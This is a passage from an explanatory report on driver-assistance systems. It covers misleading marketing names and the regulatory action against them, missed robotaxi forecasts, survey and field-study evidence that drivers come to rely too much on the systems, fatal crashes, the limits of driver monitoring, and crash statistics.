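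Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The complaint about delay is understandable as a matter of fairness to Tesla, but it has no bearing on whether the names mislead drivers.

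An administrative law judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before its dealer licence would be suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026, it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California and so avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

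Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, which it says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. For now, the case has changed what Tesla can write in its Californian marketing, but it cannot make drivers forget a name they have been hearing since 2014.

China set rules for all carmakers in April 2025, when its industry ministry told nearly 60 of their representatives not to use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Sixth Tone reported that some companies had been advertising systems as "L2+++" or "L2.99999", labels that imply a car is almost at Level 3. The public security ministry warned that companies could be fined five to ten times what they had spent on misleading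 advertisements.

Soha's *Khoe bền, khoe công nghệ nhưng đây là danh sách từ ngữ*, a Vietnamese news article based on press accounts of the April meeting, gives a longer list of restricted terms. One is "takeover", which companies may use only for Level 3 systems. The reasoning is that a person can take over only from a car that is driving itself, and in a Level 2 car the person is always the driver. If the account is right, the restriction addresses the misunderstanding that Dixon describes.

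In August 2025, two Chinese agencies published a draft notice that would forbid companies from implying that driver assistance is self-driving, according to IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025). A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers how the system communicates with the driver, its instructions and user training, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* plausibly predicts that terms such as "L2.9" will lose their marketing power as a result.

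China's approach is faster and treats competitors alike, while California's required a hearing at which Tesla could defend itself. Neither government appears to have published a survey of drivers' beliefs before and after the change. Such a survey would be cheap and would show whether changing the words is enough to change what drivers believe.

### Promises with a date

Names describe what a company sells now. Forecasts concern what it will sell later, and those with a date are easy to check.

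| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents could ride with an operator aboard in 2017, and the driverless service opened to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
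| Tesla, October 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its driverless permits in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | The first service opened in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors aboard |
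| Tesla, 2025 | The whole robotaxi fleet without monitors by the end of the year | The first such rides came in January 2026, and the whole fleet followed around August, if at all |

Brin kept his promise if a supervised ride for selected residents counts; otherwise, he was three years late. Cruise was also about three years late, and its service did not last. Both companies eventually did roughly what they had said they would, so the sceptics who thought it impossible were also wrong.

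Forecasts of how many cars would be in service were the least accurate. Six years after Tesla was supposed to have a million robotaxis, Waymo had just over 3,000. A company can get a few cars to work in one suburb long before it can run them everywhere, and that difference is rarely clear from headlines about the first car.

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so the table overstates how often companies get it wrong. It also doesn't measure how many people heard or believed the promises. The same gap in evidence mattered in court when a federal appeals court ruled that owners could not sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

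The name "Full Self-Driving Capability" can also serve as a promise, because a buyer could take "capability" to mean something the car already did or something it would do after a future update. Tesla later added "(Supervised)", which removes much of that ambiguity, although "Full Self-Driving" still suggests that the car needs no supervision.

### Whether people expect too much

Surveys offer some support for the common claim that expectations have outpaced the technology. In AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected partly automated systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car by themselves, which none could do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) found only marginal changes in public perceptions and attitudes between 2018 and 2020.

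Other surveys seem to show the reverse, since people who expected too much of the cars would be unlikely to be so reluctant to ride in one. Singer and Jenness cite a 2020 AAA survey in which only 12% of Americans would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them inside. In AAA's February 2025 survey, 13% of drivers would trust one, and 61% were afraid to ride in one. The market-research company J.D. Power scored public confidence in automated vehicles at 39 out of 100 in 2024.

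Some people must hold both views, however. If 40% expected driver assistance to drive the car and only 12% would trust a self-driving car, at least 28% expected the first but would not trust the second. The surveys were more than a year apart and asked different questions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the overlap is too large to dismiss.

The two views are also compatible, since someone can believe that a car is able to drive itself and think it does so badly. Similarly, nearly all participants in the AutonoDrive experiment knew they had to watch the road, but many still credited the car with abilities it lacked. The surveys also cover different situations. The owner of a car with driver assistance can still steer and brake, while a robotaxi passenger cannot.

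It is harder to tell whether the public now expects too little of driverless services. The 13% figure looks very low given Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, but AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, while Waymo's record covers one company in a few cities and still proves little about deaths. Someone in a town without robotaxis who would not trust a self-driving car has made no obvious mistake, though a Phoenix resident who avoids Waymo because they think it injures people more often than human drivers do is probably wrong.

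AAA's questions about trust and fear don't show whether respondents have an accurate idea of how safe the cars are. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people how often they think a particular service crashes compared with human drivers, then check the answers against the record. J.D. Power has found far more confidence among people who have ridden in a robotaxi than among those who haven't, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the distrust. But confident people are also more likely to try a robotaxi, so the ride itself may explain only some of the difference.

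Exaggerated claims for driver assistance may contribute to people being too confident at first and later doubting services that work. In the cruise-control experiment, people who had read an overly favourable description started with high trust but ended with less than any other group. To test whether the same happens on the road, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, from their first car with driver assistance to their first chance to ride in a robotaxi.

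## Why owners treat driver assistance as self-driving

An owner who switches on driver assistance takes on much of a safety operator's job, but no employer has selected the owner for it or staged failures on a track for practice. Nobody enforces a break after two hours or calls when the owner looks tired, and the passenger seat is often empty. Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road even though she had training and a camera facing her seat.

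Owners have some advantages over operators, since they drive a finished product rather than a prototype and can switch the system off whenever they like. But there are far more owners than operators. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of nine large carmakers in which 54% of 2023 vehicles had lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together make a Level 2 system.

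### How uneventful trips teach drivers to look away

Overreliance means using a system as if it could do more than it can. It usually builds up gradually, because looking away from the road has an immediate benefit and very rarely has bad consequences. Suppose a car needs its driver's help once every 200 miles, and the driver is looking at something else a tenth of the time. The driver will be looking away when needed about once every 2,000 miles, and most of those times will correct late rather than crash. A driver could go months without a serious scare and reasonably conclude that a quick look at the phone does no harm.

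Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded this change in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Ten volunteers each drove a camera-equipped Volvo S90 for a month. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they handled a phone or other electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

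IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) found that, after ten drivers had used Pilot Assist for a month, their odds of being disengaged were more than three times as high as at the beginning, and their odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high. These are corrected figures. The ones first published were lower because of errors in coding the video. Odds exaggerate a change when the behaviour is common. If the share of time spent disengaged rose from 10% to 25%, for example, the odds would triple, but the share would be only two and a half times as high. Even so, the drivers' habits changed a good deal in four weeks.

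Drivers using only adaptive cruise control, who still had to steer, were no more disengaged than when they drove by hand. Steering may therefore keep people attentive in a way that controlling speed does not, but only four of the ten drivers used cruise control by itself once they knew both systems, and they rarely did so.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to 29 commuters around Boston. Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

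| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Pilot Assist software | Original | Lane centring cut out less often | Also gave more urgent warnings to hold the wheel |
| Emphasis of the training | The system's limits | The system's limits | The system's benefits |
| Highway time spent holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Highway time spent on any task needing hands and eyes | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
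| Distraction while using Pilot Assist | Rose in the second fortnight | Rose in the second fortnight | High from the start |

The percentages cover all highway driving, whether or not the automation was on. Drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of that time, so the 17-fold increase in the earlier analysis probably started from a very low level.

Group C's results are the hardest to interpret. Its training stressed the system's benefits, as the AutonoDrive campaign did, and its drivers were distracted almost immediately. But the group also had better lane centring and different warnings, and it had only nine drivers. If they all drove equally far, one person who held a phone 80% of the time would account for nearly the whole 9%. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the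 published version, suggests another explanation, that these drivers spent a lot of time on roads where the system worked well. They would have had few failures to warn them.

All 29 drivers had about 90 minutes of individual training, including a drive with a researcher. Few buyers get that much training, and these drivers also knew that cameras were recording them, so ordinary owners may well be less attentive.

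### Learning to satisfy the alarm

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders, but drivers adapt to those too. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the Volvo trial and a study of Tesla's Autopilot. In the Tesla study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, according to Malay Mail (2024). That is about one warning every three miles. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

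The drivers had learned from the car's reminders that nudging the wheel would stop them. A nudge shows that a driver has noticed the warning, but not that they have looked at the traffic. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that people trained to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention will do so.

Malay Mail also reports that the 29 Volvo drivers were distracted 30% of the time, which the researchers called "exceedingly high". The totals in the table above are lower, so the 30% figure may cover only driving with Pilot Assist on, or may include other distractions such as conversation.

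### What regular users say

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), another IIHS survey, asked owners what they thought they could safely do. It covered 200 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Tesla's Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving, such as eating or texting, with the system on than without it.

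Users of different driver assistance systems varied widely in how far they trusted them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Each group had about 200 people, so chance could explain part of the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot, but ProPILOT's figure is far too low to be explained by chance.

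These results complicate the argument about names, because the public had expected more of "Autopilot" than of "Super Cruise", yet Super Cruise users were the most willing to treat their cars as self-driving. This is most likely because Super Cruise lets them take their hands off the wheel for long periods, so they feel as if they are being driven. Its advertisements encouraged that impression by showing drivers clapping along to a song. Age and sex may also matter, since most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were more mixed.

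The survey was not based on observed driving, so respondents may not do everything they said they were comfortable doing. But many said they had suddenly had to take over because the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. These people had experienced the system's limits and still used it regularly.

### Three crashes

The first widely known death in a car using Autopilot happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car drove under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing its driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the truck driver should have given way, but also that the Tesla's driver was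 inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design allowed this.

The NTSB has since reached the same conclusion in every crash it has investigated involving a Level 2 system. Its latest report, from March 2026, covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on mapped highways.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
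|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70 | 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 because of roadworks |
| What the car hit | A car stopped in the centre lane at night | Two cars stopped in the left lane at night |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Likely distraction | The navigation screen | A phone |
| Alcohol | No sign in the Ford's driver | The Ford's driver was impaired |
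| Braking or swerving before impact | None | None |
| Deaths | One | Two |

In San Antonio, Ford's monitoring camera recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the screen for four of those seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car travelled about 175 feet during his longest look at the screen, which lasted 1.6 seconds. He told police he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

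Ford's system was very unlikely to save him. Above 65 miles per hour, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving, because Ford worried that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped traffic and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. The automatic emergency braking did not have the same limit, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system's confidence to be high enough to brake for a stationary car at high speed at night.

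A driver is unlikely to discover this by experience, because the car slows smoothly behind moving traffic thousands of times and approaching a stopped car looks the same from the driver's seat. In both crashes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane shortly before the Ford arrived. This shows that an attentive driver could have avoided the obstacle, although the driver who swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

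Philadelphia is a weaker example of overreliance, because a driver impaired by alcohol might have crashed in any car. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set. She was also driving 27 miles per hour over the limit of 45, and at that speed a car needs about two and a half times the distance to stop. BlueCruise made the speeding easier, since its hands-free mode works at up to 80 miles per hour even in roadworks with a lower limit.

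Her latest spell of hands-free driving had lasted only 86 seconds. That makes complacency a likelier explanation than the vigilance decrement.

Investigators inferred overreliance in both cases. The data show where the drivers were facing but not what they believed about the car. The man in San Antonio told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention. He may have meant it, and he was paying attention by the measure his car used.

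According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is a fair description of the equipment, but it also means that BlueCruise was working as Ford intended when it drove into stopped cars at over 70 miles per hour while its driver monitoring recorded both drivers as attentive.

### What driver monitoring can detect

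Older driver monitoring systems measure torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. They are cheap, but they can't detect whether a driver holding the wheel is reading a message. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. BlueCruise uses both methods in its hands-required mode and gives its first warning after 15 seconds without torque. In its hands-free mode, it relies on the camera.

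If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, BlueCruise shows a message, usually with a chime. It then adds a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes to a crawl or a stop. This works reasonably well when a driver has fallen asleep, but the San Antonio driver looked up every second or two, and any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

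Europe's car-safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, sets a stricter test for cars that want its top rating.

| | Ford's system in 2024 | Euro NCAP's test |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
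| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detected |

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the first long glance it counted began slightly earlier. Either way, a car that met the European test should have given him at least one more warning. It is less clear that another warning would have kept his attention on the road. After an alert eight seconds before impact, he looked back at the road, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

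The camera also failed in Philadelphia, where it recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Investigators recreated her position in an identical car and found that the system could not tell a person looking at the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, with either kind of sensor, and carmakers have to keep fixing the weaknesses those drivers exploit.

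A lockout goes further than a warning by switching the system off and preventing drivers from restarting it for a time. This gives them a reason to pay attention, since they lose the convenience if they don't. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users told IIHS that their system had shut down and would not restart, though some had confused a brief interruption with a lockout. Lockouts are evidently common, which suggests that they are either too mild to change drivers' habits or have to happen several times before they work.

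In the same survey, the vast majority of people who had received reminders found them helpful, and most respondents said lockouts would make them feel safer once someone had explained their purpose. This suggests that stricter monitoring may annoy customers less than carmakers might fear, although drivers may be less tolerant of a real lockout than their survey answers imply.

When IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. Both of Tesla's systems and Ford's BlueCruise were rated poor. The ratings measure whether a system has the features that researchers think necessary, such as watching the driver's eyes and hands and escalating its alerts quickly. They do not measure crashes, so a good rating would suggest that a system's safeguards work but would not prove it.

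### How a jury divided the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, Electrek reports. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the pedestrians.

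Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's braking. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had sold a system meant for motorways but let drivers use it on a two-lane country road, monitored them poorly, and described the system in terms that invited trust.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible. It held Tesla 33% responsible, for a defective design and for failing to warn users. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

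Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending that summer, when business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and emphasises that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises another objection, that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

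The split of fault barely supports the first argument, because a jury can think that a driver caused most of the damage and still think that the company behaved badly. Whether Florida law allows this much punishment is a separate question for the appeals court. The Chamber's point about hindsight is stronger, because few cars in 2019 tracked their drivers' eyes. But the alternatives were already on sale, since Super Cruise tracked drivers' eyes and worked only on mapped highways.

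It is harder to say what Tesla could have prevented. If Autopilot had refused to switch on there, McGee would have known that he was steering and might have left the phone on the floor. But drivers also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation. The jury had to settle on a percentage, and its figure of 33% is a judgement about responsibility, not a measurement of how much Autopilot raised the risk.

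Still, a civil jury here heard evidence about the design and made the company pay for its share, whereas in Tempe only the operator faced a court.

### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Inattention would matter less if driver-assistance systems prevented more crashes than inattention caused, and Tesla says they do. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles in Teslas using Autopilot and one per 963,000 miles in Teslas not using it, compared with a national average of about one per 702,000 miles.

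Teslas on Autopilot crash about seven times less often per mile than Teslas without it, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose a driver crashes once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and the assistance has no effect on either rate. If 95% of the assisted miles but only 30% of the others are on motorways, the driver will crash once per 1.74 million assisted miles and once per 645,000 unassisted ones, so the assistance will appear to make driving 2.7 times safer.

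Road type might not explain the whole gap, but other differences also make the system look safer. Drivers tend to switch it off in bad weather or confusing roadworks, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. The national average is an even worse comparison because, as with Waymo, it includes drivers of all ages and incomes and many older cars without modern emergency braking. Tesla also counts only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the average is based on crashes reported to the police.

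Tesla's figures don't show whether Autopilot is safe or dangerous. The company could make them much more useful by publishing crash counts and miles driven for each type of road.

Official crash reports cannot fill the gap either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Much of the difference comes from how companies learn of crashes, so a company that collects less data looks safer. Tesla's cars notify it automatically of many crashes. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

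Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they cover all the crashes that owners claim for, whoever makes the car, and researchers can compare the same model with and without a feature. Reagan and colleagues note that such studies have repeatedly found fewer crashes in cars with warning and emergency-braking systems. But in 2020, IIHS reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed an added benefit from lane centring, and an analysis of Nissan and BMW cars that it published in 2024 again found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

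This is better evidence than Tesla's, though it could miss a modest benefit or harm. If owners use the system on miles that would otherwise produce a tenth of their crashes, and it prevents a fifth of those, their claims fall by only 2%. Detecting a change that small would require data from a very large number of cars. For now, the evidence supports buying a car for its emergency braking and treating lane centring as a convenience.

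### Recalls, investigations and rules

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. It immediately opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, since updated cars were still crashing.

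NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that the software ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. These inquiries concern how the car drives more than how the owner watches, but the two are connected because the driver was supposed to catch each of these mistakes.

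After the NTSB's hearing in March 2026, the journalist David Shepardson reported that NHTSA also had three investigations of Ford's BlueCruise pending. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. Drivers can currently switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and the NTSB wants Ford to keep it on whenever the system is running.

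The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked for standard crash data from automated cars in 2017, after the Williston crash, and for driver monitoring standards in 2020. By 2026, NHTSA had researched driver monitoring but set no standard, and it had dropped a plan to consider requiring more crash data from automated cars. NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a defect, but a recall addresses one maker's system after people have been hurt.

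The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the car is steering itself. Drivers who never use lane centring should benefit too, since people also look at phones when driving by hand. China's mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect in January 2027.

### Cars that let the driver look away

If people are bad at monitoring a reliable machine, a carmaker could remove the need to by selling a Level 3 system, which lets drivers read or watch a film until it alerts them to take over. Mercedes-Benz introduced one in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic, and Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) links to a report that Ford will offer its first Level 3 system in 2028.

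Level 3 removes a contradiction in Level 2, where the car does everything that holds a driver's attention but the driver must stay attentive anyway. In a Level 3 car, the San Antonio driver's glances at the navigation screen would have been acceptable, but the car would have had to detect the stopped Honda by itself. A system that ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 miles per hour could not do that. Level 3 therefore requires much better sensing or much lower speeds, and Mercedes began with lower speeds.

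The takeover is then the difficult part. Some drivers in the takeover experiments responded very slowly, and an owner absorbed in a film may need to put down a tablet and work out what is happening. A car that gives ten seconds' notice and can stop safely if nobody responds would handle most of these delays. Stopping in a live lane on a fast road would be less safe, because the car would become the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit.

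Owners would also have to keep track of which system was on. The same car will probably offer Level 3 on some roads and Level 2 on others, with different duties in each. In Philadelphia, the Ford's assistance changed state four times in 27 seconds before settling into hands-free mode. In San Antonio, the car twice switched from hands-free to hands-required driving and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, which he did within two seconds each time. He responded well to a clear request but neglected the continuous, unprompted duty to watch the road. An owner who spends half of each commute at Level 3, free to watch a film, may find that duty even harder when the car returns to Level 2.
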